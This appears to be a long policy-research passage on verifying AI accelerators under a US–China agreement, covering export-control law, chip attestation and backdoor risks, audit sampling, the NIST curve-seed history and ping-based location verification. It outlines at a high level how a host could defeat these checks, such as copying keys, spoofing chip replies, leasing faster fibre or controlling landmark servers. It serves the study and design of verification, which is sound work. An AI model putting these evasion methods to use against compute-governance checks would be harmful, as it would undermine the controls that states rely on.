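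The military-intelligence rule could matter more for a treaty. Intelligence agencies often employ a state's best specialists in attacking hardware, so China might want some of them to examine a verification chip. An American university that helped them would risk breaking the rule, but US government employees and their support contractors may help them as part of an official programme that the law authorises. Some testing might therefore be legal for an American government laboratory but not for an independent one.

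### The guidance on Huawei's chips

BIS believes that American law covers many Ascend chips, even though they are Chinese products. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It presumes that their designers or manufacturers broke US export rules, because they probably used American software or equipment without the necessary licences. The same reasoning applies to other Chinese-designed chips above the performance threshold.

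General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use, transfer or service an item they know is connected with an export violation. BIS put companies on notice about Ascend chips by publishing the guidance. Penalties can include prison, fines and loss of export privileges.

BIS promised not to take action against anyone who obtains a chip such as the Ascend solely for technical analysis or evaluation of an individual chip's capabilities. It gave destructive testing as an example. An American laboratory could probably rely on this to buy an Ascend chip, open it and check whether an attacker could read its keys. The promise is less likely to cover a laboratory that connects hundreds of Ascend chips and runs a training job to see whether their combined records are accurate, because that looks more like use than analysis of an individual chip.

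The laboratory would probably need a licence to tell Huawei privately how to fix a weakness it found, because it would be giving technology to a company on the Entity List. It could publish the advice instead, but attackers would then see it before Huawei had repaired the chips. BIS's promise is also only a statement of enforcement policy, which it could withdraw without changing the underlying prohibition.

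### Limits on the Chinese side

Chinese engineers face their own export controls. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. It applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides a controlled item to a foreigner, so a disclosure inside China can count as an export, much like a deemed export. China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. A 2020 revision added the design of cryptographic chips to the technologies that require permission. A Chinese company needs preliminary approval before it can begin substantive negotiations with a foreign party over these technologies. Huawei might therefore need permission to negotiate over sharing the design of a root of trust.

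China's state secrets law is harder to plan around because an engineer may not know how information will be classified until an official decides. The law covers science and technology, and a revision that took effect in 2024 added protection for "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. Weaknesses in a chip used by the government, or the layout of a data centre, could plausibly fall into either category.

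Chinese data rules would affect what a finished verification system could report. Companies must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, and the Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits them from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without approval. BIS investigates export crimes, so a Chinese data centre could break the law-enforcement rule by answering a BIS request for chip locations. Sending the same information to an international treaty body might not break that rule, though officials could still classify the information as important data.

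China regulates cryptography under a separate law, in force since 2020. The government requires licences to import or export some commercial cryptographic products, and operators of critical infrastructure must meet national cryptography requirements. Chinese officials would probably want the verification system to support Chinese algorithms such as SM2, a method for signing messages, alongside the ones American chips use, and a published protocol could allow both.

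A 2021 rule on security flaws may be the most awkward Chinese rule for joint testing. Suppliers of network products must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Nobody may give details of an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organisation other than the product's supplier. If a Chinese researcher broke into a jointly designed security chip, the researcher could tell its foreign manufacturer but perhaps not the American members of the test team. The American side would also worry that the ministry could learn of a weakness before anyone had fixed it.

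### Six tasks under both sets of rules

In the table, "free" means engineers appear not to need a licence, "licensable" means officials could plausibly grant one, and "blocked" means they would normally refuse. These labels apply to Chinese participants with no military-intelligence role. The judgments about Chinese law are less certain because Chinese officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret or important.

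| Task | Under US rules | Under Chinese rules | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a verification protocol | Free: exclusions for published information and standards work | Free, unless it contains secret or restricted technology | High for US law, moderate for Chinese law |
| Write open-source security firmware | Free if the work is public: exclusion for published software, with a condition for encryption | Probably free, but rules on undisclosed flaws apply | Fairly high for public code, low for private drafts |
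| Share an accelerator's internal design | Blocked for a transfer to China: presumption of denial for chip technology | Licensable at best for a Chinese design: technology export and secrecy rules | High for US law, moderate for Chinese law |
| Test a feature on an H200 in China | Licensable: case-by-case review of the hardware | Licensable: import approval and data rules | High about the rules, low about the outcome |
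| Test a feature on an Ascend chip with American staff | Tolerated for analysis of a single chip, otherwise licensable at best: General Prohibition 10 and the Entity List | Probably licensable if Huawei shares design details | Low |
| Manufacture a joint device | Licensable for a simple chip, probably blocked for an advanced one made in China | Licensable: cryptography and technology export rules | Low |

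Open-source firmware is the most advanced of these tasks that engineers could start now. Published encryption source code stays outside the regulations as long as its authors notify BIS and the National Security Agency of any non-standard cryptography. The safest approach would be to work in a public repository from the first draft, especially if Huawei employees contribute. But an H200 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so publishing the code would not be enough to add a feature to the chip. Nvidia would have to join the project, probably using interface details that it could not share with the Chinese participants.

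For the H200 test, researchers could try to use chips that China has already bought, which would avoid a new hardware licence. They would still have to check the conditions on the original sale and the classification of any software they sent. Chinese researchers could also log in to a few H200s in another country. A test of attestation software would need far fewer chips than it would take to reach the November 2026 limit on remote access. BIS (2026) said that rule was meant to bring remote access into line with limits on physical shipments, so this option might not last.

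A test of an operation counter needs a training job to count, and retraining a small published model would raise fewer questions than retraining a Chinese partner's private one. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, interprets a May 2025 BIS policy as a warning to cloud companies that Chinese customers may be training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Remote access would also rule out the most important test for a treaty, whether someone with physical access to the chip can forge its reports.

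Whether export law allows joint manufacture depends heavily on the kind of device. A small security processor would fall far below the performance thresholds for AI chips, and a factory could make it with older technology. If the factory used an advanced process, it would have to start by presuming that the chip was a restricted AI chip. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways manufacturers can overcome this presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved or authorised list. An older process would therefore be legally simpler, even if the chip were slower.

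Americans could more easily help at a Chinese factory known to make only older chips than at one that also makes advanced ones, provided that its owner was not on the Entity List. Under the restrictions on US persons, assembly, testing and packaging generally do not count as production, so the partners could have the chips made in a third country and then packaged and inspected in China. Further export rules would apply, however, because the security processor uses encryption.

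China could also withhold materials. Some chips contain gallium or germanium, and China has a near-total ban on exporting related dual-use items to the United States. Beijing has suspended that ban until January 27, 2027, according to 王's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that a separate ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations is suspended for two months from November 10, though exporters must still apply for licences. A multi-year hardware project would need longer-lasting permission than either government now offers.

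Most of the American limits in the table are regulations, which BIS can change without the usual public notice and comment. The regulations already include licence exceptions for equipment used by IAEA safeguards inspectors and by inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and these are a precedent for a treaty exemption. A similar exception could cover test chips, unpublished security findings and named Chinese laboratories while leaving the controls on accelerator designs in place. China would need to give its engineers matching permission, including an exemption from the rule against sharing undisclosed flaws.

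## Why each side distrusts a security feature the other controls

Even if both governments let their engineers build a verification feature together, either could still doubt its reports. When an American accelerator is in a Chinese data centre, an American company controls the keys and firmware behind every attestation, while China has physical control of the chip. Each side therefore has a way to cheat that the other would struggle to detect, and inspecting a finished chip removes only some of the doubt.

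### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the US government wants proof that an H200 in a Chinese data centre is genuine and running agreed firmware. That proof relies on a private key, which the chip either generates itself during manufacture or receives from a machine on the production line. Harack and colleagues mention an industry standard in which each chip often receives its unique secret after manufacture. Anyone who handles such a secret could keep a copy and use it to sign reports in the chip's name from another computer. China would have to worry about fabricated evidence of a violation if Americans had the copy, while the United States would have to worry about fabricated evidence of compliance if China had it.

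The maker then uses its own root key to sign a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a real H200. Anyone who controlled the root key could certify chips that do not exist, so everyone else must trust the maker to guard it and use it honestly. Because Nvidia must obey American court orders and export rules, Chinese officials would have to consider that Washington might direct how it uses the root key, perhaps under an order that Nvidia could not discuss.

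Each time the chip starts, a small program stored permanently inside it calculates a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The program can also refuse firmware that lacks the maker's signature. Baker and colleagues point out that the earliest firmware reports on itself, so a malicious version could give the fingerprint of a clean one. The maker's authority to sign updates creates a separate problem, because a harmful update with a valid signature would pass the same check as a harmless one. The Chinese operator could refuse an update, but might then miss security fixes or break an agreement that required current firmware.

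The verifying state sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number, the chip's identity and the firmware fingerprint. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report. The verifying state must still trust that the signing key has never left the chip. It must also know that the security circuits control the rest of the accelerator, because Baker and colleagues warn that a root of trust could be a decoy.

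Finally, the verifying state checks the chip's signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the maker's public root key, which are calculations anyone can repeat. It also compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware and checks that the maker has not withdrawn the certificate. The maker normally supplies both the list and the certificate's status. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states could produce the approved fingerprints together by simulating a correct start-up inside a confidential-computing system. The states would then not need the maker's list, but they would have to trust that system, which has its own root of trust.

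### Who the maker would help

The risks change when the maker is on the same side as the host. A mutual agreement would produce at least three combinations:

| Chips being checked | Host state's main fear | Verifying state's main fear |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China, checked by the United States | The maker has hidden access or can disable the chips | The host tampers with the chips |
| Nvidia chips in the United States, checked by China | Reports reveal secrets | The maker helps the host to fake reports |
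| Huawei chips in China, checked by the United States | Reports reveal secrets | The maker helps the host to fake reports |

Public arguments about backdoors in Nvidia's chips concern only the top row. In the other two rows, the host might not need to attack a chip, because the maker could certify a simulated chip. Baker and colleagues conclude that hardware needs the strongest checks when the verifying state distrusts the supplier and the host operates the equipment, as in both of these cases.

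American officials would be unlikely to accept Huawei's certificates on trust. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and Huawei must report flaws in its products to a ministry. But China would face the same problem with most of the accelerators in the United States. If an agreement treated Nvidia's root key as neutral and Huawei's as suspect, China would have to accept a risk that the United States had refused.

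### What China would fear

A hidden function could be very small. Ansari describes a proposed security block that checks whether a chip has permission to work and needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, about one two-millionth of the 80 billion in an H100. The proposal is for thousands of declared blocks spread across the chip, but an undeclared one could be just as small. The maker might not need any extra circuits if it could add hidden access through a signed firmware update.

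Remote disablement could also be an official feature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses chips that work only while they hold a valid licence. It suggests that location reports could help find and deactivate smuggled chips in countries under export controls. It describes the wider aim as controlling access to large-scale computing under rules "agreed by democratic nations". A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to switch off Chinese computers under rules China had no part in making.

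Harack and colleagues note that the state hosting the chips could issue the licences itself while the verifying state watched. The United States would then no longer control the declared off switch, but China would still want to know whether the chip contained an undeclared one.

Honest reports could be harmful too. Harack and colleagues warn that accurate location reports create a severe conflict between transparency and security for organisations such as armed forces. Someone who collected enough reports could learn which sites held the most accelerators and when China moved the chips. In a war, that record could help an enemy choose targets. Less precise locations would reduce the danger but make it harder to catch a host that had moved chips to an undeclared site nearby.

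Chipmakers need the power to withdraw certificates, because a stolen key would otherwise remain useful to the thief forever. But if Washington ordered Nvidia to withdraw the certificates of every accelerator in China during a crisis over Taiwan, China could no longer use those chips to prove that it was complying with the agreement, even though they could still train models. China might then appear to have broken the agreement because of an American decision.

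A milder version could happen through ordinary export enforcement. If the Commerce Department put a Chinese data-centre operator on the Entity List, Nvidia would generally need a licence to send it new firmware. Without one, the operator's chips could fall behind the approved version and start failing their checks. An agreement would have to specify what a failed check means when the verifying state's own laws caused it.

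### What the United States would fear

China could keep the chips for years in buildings it guards, and could destroy spare ones to learn how to attack the rest. Physical attacks have already defeated the attestation features of commercial processors. Nvidia sold Hopper-generation chips to China in 2026, and Harack and colleagues note that it did not intend confidential computing on Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

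A host that had one chip's key could make another computer answer verification requests in that chip's place while the chip did forbidden work. This would matter little for a single chip, but a method that worked on every chip of the same design could hide a large training run.

The chip industry's security record gives the United States little reason for confidence. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Hardware specialists told the researchers that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. The researchers also found that Nvidia's accelerators lacked a region reserved for security functions, which would be simpler to protect than a processor that does many other things.

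A chipmaker can repair some firmware remotely, but not a flaw in the circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The host would lose the use of its accelerators while it waited for replacements, and would need export licences for any American ones. China might therefore dispute a reported flaw even if it did not intend to exploit it.

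Frequent checks would leave less time for tampering. Harack and colleagues describe a system in which each chip must answer a signed challenge every few seconds. The system works only if the host has not already copied the keys, so inspectors might have to watch the installation. AI chips also break down often, so a missed answer is weak evidence of cheating.

Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper evidence, comparable to IAEA verification, rather than a chip that nobody can break. This is more realistic, since the verifying state mainly needs to learn of an attack in time to respond. But somebody has to check for the evidence, so seals and cameras would bring inspectors back into the data centre, and China would want to examine the cameras as well.

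Protecting a chip from the host country can make that country more suspicious of it. An enclosure that keeps Chinese technicians from reaching the keys would also prevent Chinese auditors from seeing what else is inside. China could ask for a few opened samples, but it would still need to know that the sealed chips were the same.

### Why a denial cannot settle the matter

When Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected security risks in the H20, the company denied that its chips had backdoors. A company that had installed one under a secret order would have said the same, so the denial should not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

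Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to avoid backdoors, because it would lose customers worldwide if one were proven. This makes a backdoor less likely, whether or not the company denies having one. But Nvidia's managers could sincerely deny a backdoor and be wrong. An employee, a contractor or an intelligence agency could have altered the design without their knowledge, and an accidental flaw could give an attacker the same access. Today's managers also cannot guarantee what a future government would order their successors to do.

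An audit would provide better evidence. The simplest step, reading the source code, could reveal an obvious remote-control function or a careless use of keys. If auditors could also convert the source into firmware with a compiler they trusted, they could check that it matched the fingerprint from the chip. They could still miss flaws. Baker and colleagues note that programmers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system in recent years, despite having studied it for decades. A deliberate flaw could look like an accidental one. A much smaller program would be easier to check, and mathematicians might prove that it met its specification, but the proof would still assume that the hardware followed instructions correctly.

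### What auditors can learn from a finished chip

Auditors can check a chip's hardware by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope, but this destroys the chip. Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading accelerator, and no way to prove that two such chips are identical. They are unsure that even the destructive method would work on a whole chip.

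Baker and colleagues are more optimistic. Chip companies already use these methods to investigate failures and patent disputes, and auditors could save time by working on several copies at once or scanning only the security circuits. The auditors would compare the images with the layout the maker had disclosed, then check that the layout matched the design. They would still have to decide whether the design was harmless. Scanning only the security circuits would miss a backdoor elsewhere on the chip, so this would help the United States check a root of trust more than it would help China rule out hidden access.

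The value of opening a sample depends on how many chips an attacker needs to alter. If a fraction *f* of the chips contains an alteration and auditors open *n* chosen at random, their chance of including at least one altered chip is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of the accelerators in a shipment of 10,000 have been altered, opening 300 gives auditors about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Opening a chip destroys it, so at $30,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost $9 million. If only one chip in the shipment has been altered, opening 300 gives a 3% chance of finding it. Both probabilities assume that the auditors would recognise the alteration.

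Checking a random sample of chips is more useful against a kill switch, which an attacker would want in most of the chips, than against spying. Harack and colleagues note that one altered chip might be able to join a trusted group of accelerators and read large amounts of unencrypted data. If the maker had put a backdoor into the design, every sampled chip would contain it, but auditors would still have to recognise it among the other circuits.

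Export controls make such an audit harder. China can open the H20s it already owns, but a new accelerator with verification features would first need an export licence. The auditors would want hundreds of samples, the design to compare them with, and Nvidia engineers who could explain unfamiliar circuits. The Commerce Department would probably not let Nvidia send the design, and without it an auditor might be unable to tell a backdoor from an undocumented testing feature.

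Smuggled chips would be poor substitutes because Chinese auditors would not know who had handled them on the way, and Nvidia could not legally support them. Baker and colleagues cite reports that thieves have already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips, which might reduce the harm from disclosing it. But China could hardly use stolen files as the official reference in an audit with the United States.

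Lifting the export controls would not remove every obstacle to joint checks of chip design and production. Harack and colleagues expect Nvidia and TSMC to resist such checks because they could reveal the trade secrets that keep the two companies ahead. Huawei would have similar reasons to protect its designs. The most practical chips to audit are much simpler ones made with older technology, since existing methods can reliably image some of them, but these would be too slow to serve as accelerators.

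### Decades of suspicion over a few constants

Distrust of a cryptographic design can last a long time even when everyone can examine it. In the early 1990s, the US standards agency NIST proposed a signature method that the National Security Agency (NSA) had developed. Supporters of the rival RSA system claimed that the NSA was promoting the method because it contained a backdoor, according to Koblitz and Menezes in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015).

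Similar suspicions later arose about ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves. In 2000, NIST published recommended curves. Their designers had produced some of the constants that define each curve by putting arbitrary numbers, called seeds, through a hash function. Anyone could confirm that the constants came from the seeds, but the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining them. The agency might have tried huge numbers of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

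The curves became part of the certificates that protect much of the web. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that the NSA also included them in its list of algorithms for national security. This did not end the suspicion, because an agency might use a flawed system if it believed nobody else could exploit the flaw. For the same reason, Nvidia's sales to American customers are inconclusive evidence that its chips have no such flaw.

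In 2019, a researcher asked NIST where the elliptic curve seeds in its FIPS 186-4 standard had come from, and the agency replied that it had no relevant documents, according to *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, a records request published by MuckRock. The best available account was a recollection that an NSA employee had produced the seeds by hashing a joke sentence, perhaps about deserving a raise.

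That recollection was wrong. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) traced the seeds to an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026), Valsorda reports reproducing the result with a separate program. The seed for the most widely used curve, P-256, came from a run that started on August 16, 1997.

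Given this finding, the NSA would have had very little freedom to choose a weak curve. Even if it could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had only about a billion (2^30) choices. The best-known theory of how it might have planted a weakness assumed 2^70 choices, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda still cannot explain why the NSA skipped roughly half of the valid seeds, but skipping them would not have given it nearly enough choices for the theory to work.

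The suspicion had some basis. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the NSA did insert a backdoor in another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. That generator also relied on unexplained constants, and whoever chose them could keep a secret number that linked them and use it to predict the generator's later output. The NSA had also supplied the constants for the NIST curves, which were apparently innocent but had not been explained either.

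Specialists were more concerned about Dual_EC_DRBG than about the curves, because they could show how a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG would work, while years of research had found no such weakness in the curves. Valsorda says that practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves even before the seeds were explained, but that the speculation still damaged confidence in sound systems. A chip agreement could face a similar problem if it satisfied technical experts but not political leaders.

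The curves were also much easier to check than an accelerator. Their constants fit on a page, and anyone could test an explanation by repeating the calculation. Finding the right one still took 26 years because nobody had published a record of how the NSA made the seeds. The designers of a verification chip could avoid this problem by choosing constants through a public procedure and recording each step, but that would not show what the rest of the chip does.

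### Replacing a broken signature method

Attestation also depends on signatures that nobody can forge. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so the announcement does not show that any particular attestation system is broken. Still, the discoveries are a reason to make signature methods replaceable in accelerators that may stay in use for years.

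The announcement said that NIST's post-quantum standards, meant to resist attacks by quantum computers, were unaffected. But newer methods can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, although no production system was affected. A chip could sign each report with two methods based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. Pairing ECDSA with China's SM2 would add little protection, because both use elliptic curves.

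Before the chip is made, engineers would have to plan how to replace its security method later, since nobody can update code stored permanently in the chip. They would also have to decide who may authorise a change. China would fear that Nvidia might install a weaker method if it could make changes alone, and the United States would have the same fear about the Chinese operator. Requiring both governments to approve each change would stop either side from acting alone, but it would also let either government block an urgent repair.

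## How location verification works for export enforcement and for a treaty

Location verification times a chip's reply to a signal from a server to work out the farthest the chip could be from that server. It can show that an exported accelerator is outside China. With different servers, keys and rules, it could also show that an accelerator is at a site its host state has declared. It cannot find accelerators that nobody has listed, which is a manageable gap in export enforcement but a serious one in a treaty.

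### From reply time to distance

A landmark server, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. As with other attestations, the new number prevents an old reply from being reused, and the signature shows which chip answered, as long as nobody has copied its key.

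Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km per millisecond. The reply time covers the journey in both directions, so:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a company in Singapore buys an accelerator, and the chip responds to a landmark in Singapore in 12 milliseconds. The chip is therefore at most 1,200 km from the landmark. Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and mainland China is farther, so the chip is in neither. It could still be outside Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City are all within 1,200 km.

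Radio and laser links can be faster than fibre because their signals travel through air or space at about 300,000 km a second. A cautious verifier could therefore allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. The 12-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,800 km, which still excludes Hainan.

The stricter rule would fail to clear many chips that are where they should be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so at fibre speed the chip is within 933 km of the landmark and cannot plausibly be in China. At the higher speed the limit becomes 1,400 km, which includes Shanghai. After some experiments with real network timings, IAPS expected such failures to be common, perhaps occurring in more than half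 of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this chip, but covering every city that way would cost more.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

Internet traffic gets held up and often takes indirect routes, so a reply can take longer than the minimum time physics allows. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul.

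In a second IAPS example, the buyer has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai. The signal to Osaka now takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka. That circle contains most of China, but also Tokyo, where the chip is supposed to be. The reading gives officials a reason to investigate but no evidence that anyone has smuggled the chip.

Repeating the test filters out some accidental delays. A later, unsigned design note with the same title as the IAPS study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests sending about 20 signals in a row and using the fastest reply, because congestion can only add time. It also suggests comparing readings over hours or days before flagging a chip.

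A smuggler gains little by deliberately slowing a chip's replies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that the delay would make the area where the chip could be suspiciously wide, perhaps covering the whole world. An enforcement system could set a time limit and treat any chip that missed it as not yet cleared.

Speeding up the replies is more useful to a smuggler. Some designs estimate distance from the usual speed of internet traffic, which gives a smaller circle than the speed of light in fibre would. Someone who leased a private fibre line could beat the usual speed and make the chip seem closer than it was. IAPS put the cost of a line at $100 to $1,500 a mile each month. A private line would not defeat a design that uses the limit of 100 km per millisecond, because the line's signals still travel through fibre.

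An attacker could also take over the landmarks. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of them shifted a chip's estimated position by about 700 km. With a single landmark, whoever controls its clock can set the measured distance to any value.

### How processing time widens the limit

The chip needs time to sign the number. Most accelerators also cannot manage the connection themselves, so the ordinary processor in the same server has to pass the signed message on. Unless the verifier subtracts this processing time, it counts as distance:

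maximum distance in km = 100 × (round-trip time − shortest possible processing time)

If processing took at least 4 of the 12 milliseconds in the Singapore example, the chip would be within 800 km instead of 1,200 km. But the verifier has to be sure of that minimum. If the chip's owner had found a way to do the work in 1 millisecond, the chip could be up to 300 km outside the 800 km limit. If the verifier isn't sure, the safe choice is to subtract nothing and accept a wider circle.

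This is a problem for one proposed defence against stolen keys. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences that, unlike a key, no one can copy from it. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed, which varies from chip to chip. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its results for many random starting numbers. A landmark could later send the chip one of those numbers and compare its answer with the recorded result.

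On 24 H200s, the program matched a single run to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and it made no mistakes when using the better of two runs. But each run took about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. In its current form, the fingerprint could help confirm which chip was answering but not where it was. Tee and Happel say they still need to test it on more chips and at different temperatures, and to find out whether an attacker could simulate a chip's answers.

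### What an enforcement system would look like

CNAS (2025) recommended that chip designers offer software that owners could use to prove a chip was not in China. Such a system only has to rule out one country, so it can tolerate errors of hundreds of kilometres in most of the world. IAPS estimated that at most a few dozen landmarks would be enough, most of them near restricted countries.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares this method with the alternatives on whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed signals, or "pings", and physical inspections met all four criteria. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that the others all fell short on security: video inspections, posting chips to an inspector, inventory software, satellite positioning and locating a chip from the networks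 it connects to. Satellite positioning, for instance, is precise, but IAPS cites an experiment in which researchers faked the signals with about $200 of equipment.

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. But pings only produce leads, and someone still has to find out why a chip has stopped responding or responds slowly. CSET therefore prefers a central ping system, with inspections to follow up its leads.

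CSET describes the cost of location verification as feasible but "non-trivial". IAPS had estimated less than $1 million to set up the system and run it for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives a higher estimate of up to $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the top of that range is small for a chipmaker like Nvidia, so cost is unlikely to determine whether the system goes ahead. These figures do not include the inspections.

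CSET's proposal centres on a single organisation that would know where each chip should be, even after several resales. The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, shows why this is needed. According to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. On December 3, 2026, senators repeatedly asked Nvidia's chief executive how many chips Megaspeed had received, and he did not give a number. Without a record of who holds the chips, officials would not know which chips should respond to a location check.

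CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. It would let companies choose their own verification methods at first, and BIS could require the best ones after a trial.

CSET supports location verification with reservations, and thinks its weaknesses have received too little attention. One weakness is that a chip can respond only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the method is of little use during shipping and storage, as Avellar and Grunewald note. If a smuggler took a shipment from a warehouse, officials would probably notice only when the chips failed to come online.

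Physical inspections can also be fooled. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro group showed inspectors non-working copies of servers, with fake serial-number stickers, in place of machines it had already sent to China. A ping would have exposed the copies, because a server without a working chip cannot sign anything. Inspectors, in turn, can clear an honest data centre when a ping raises suspicion about it.

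Even a correct location reveals little about who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. Since November 2026, US rules have restricted large-scale remote use of this kind, so officials need customer records as well as locations.

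### What already works on Nvidia's chips

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the method already works on H100s, which suggests that older chips would not need new hardware. This version uses the delay in the chip's replies to check whether the chip is within a feasible distance of the landmark. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer now at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that adding the feature would not be much work for Nvidia. A demonstration with a cooperative owner does not show how well the system would work against someone trying to fool it.

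Nvidia has built its own location verification technology, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). It is part of optional software that data-centre operators can install to monitor the health and inventory of their chips. The software uses the chips' confidential-computing features and times their communication with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it would locate chips about as well as other internet-based services do. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features, and was considering versions for older chips.

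Nvidia's program could help an honest customer reassure a supplier or regulator, but it would do little against smuggling while it remained optional. Nvidia also runs the servers, whereas CSET wants a third party to run them.

### Redesigning the system for a treaty

Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that could later support international agreements on AI. Export enforcement would be a good test of the firmware, the registry and the handling of false alarms. But a treaty with China would need a different system in most other respects.

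| Design choice | Export enforcement | Treaty between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The chip is not in China | The chip is at its declared site |
| Chips covered | Controlled American chips sold abroad | American and Chinese chips in both countries |
| Who runs the landmarks | Nvidia, or a third party that BIS certifies | Both states, or a body that both accept |
| Where the landmarks are | Mostly in permitted countries near China | At or beside declared data centres |
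| Who holds the keys | The American chipmaker | Makers in both countries, with a jointly checked list of chips |
| Who receives the reports | BIS or the chipmaker | Both states, or a shared body |
| What a missing reply leads to | An investigation of the owner | An explanation from the host state, then an inspection |

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for the rule about declared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, reported the number, type and location of the weapons that the treaties limited. Each checked the other's reports with satellites and regular on-site inspections. Under an AI treaty, timed replies could replace some on-site inspections.

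The rule would require much greater precision. The Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia is about 400 km from Beijing, so even over a perfectly straight cable, a signal would take at least 4 milliseconds to travel from a landmark in Beijing to the centre's chips and back. A 4-millisecond round trip would show only that the chips were within 400 km of Beijing, an area with room for many undeclared data centres. Landmarks in several directions would narrow the area, but the unsigned design note cites an accuracy of about 100 km for a test in Europe that used 80 landmarks.

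Location verification would probably be less precise in China because, according to the same note, internet filtering and the structure of the network could cause longer delays and strange routes. The note describes this as a minor problem, since export enforcement needs precision only in the countries where chips are allowed. Under a treaty, however, the delays would affect the sites that the United States most wanted to check.

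The obvious solution is to put a landmark inside or next to each declared data centre and connect it directly to the chips. A reply within half a millisecond would mean the chip was within 50 km of the landmark. At this range, processing time becomes the main source of error, because each unexplained millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance. Both states would therefore need to measure the shortest time in which the chips could sign a reply.

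A local landmark gives the host a new way to cheat, because moving it together with the chips would leave the reply times unchanged. Inspectors would have to fix the landmark in place and check its seals, or compare its position with other landmarks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that satellite links could support or replace timing over the internet, if they were secure and affordable. These links would avoid the Chinese network, but each site would need an antenna.

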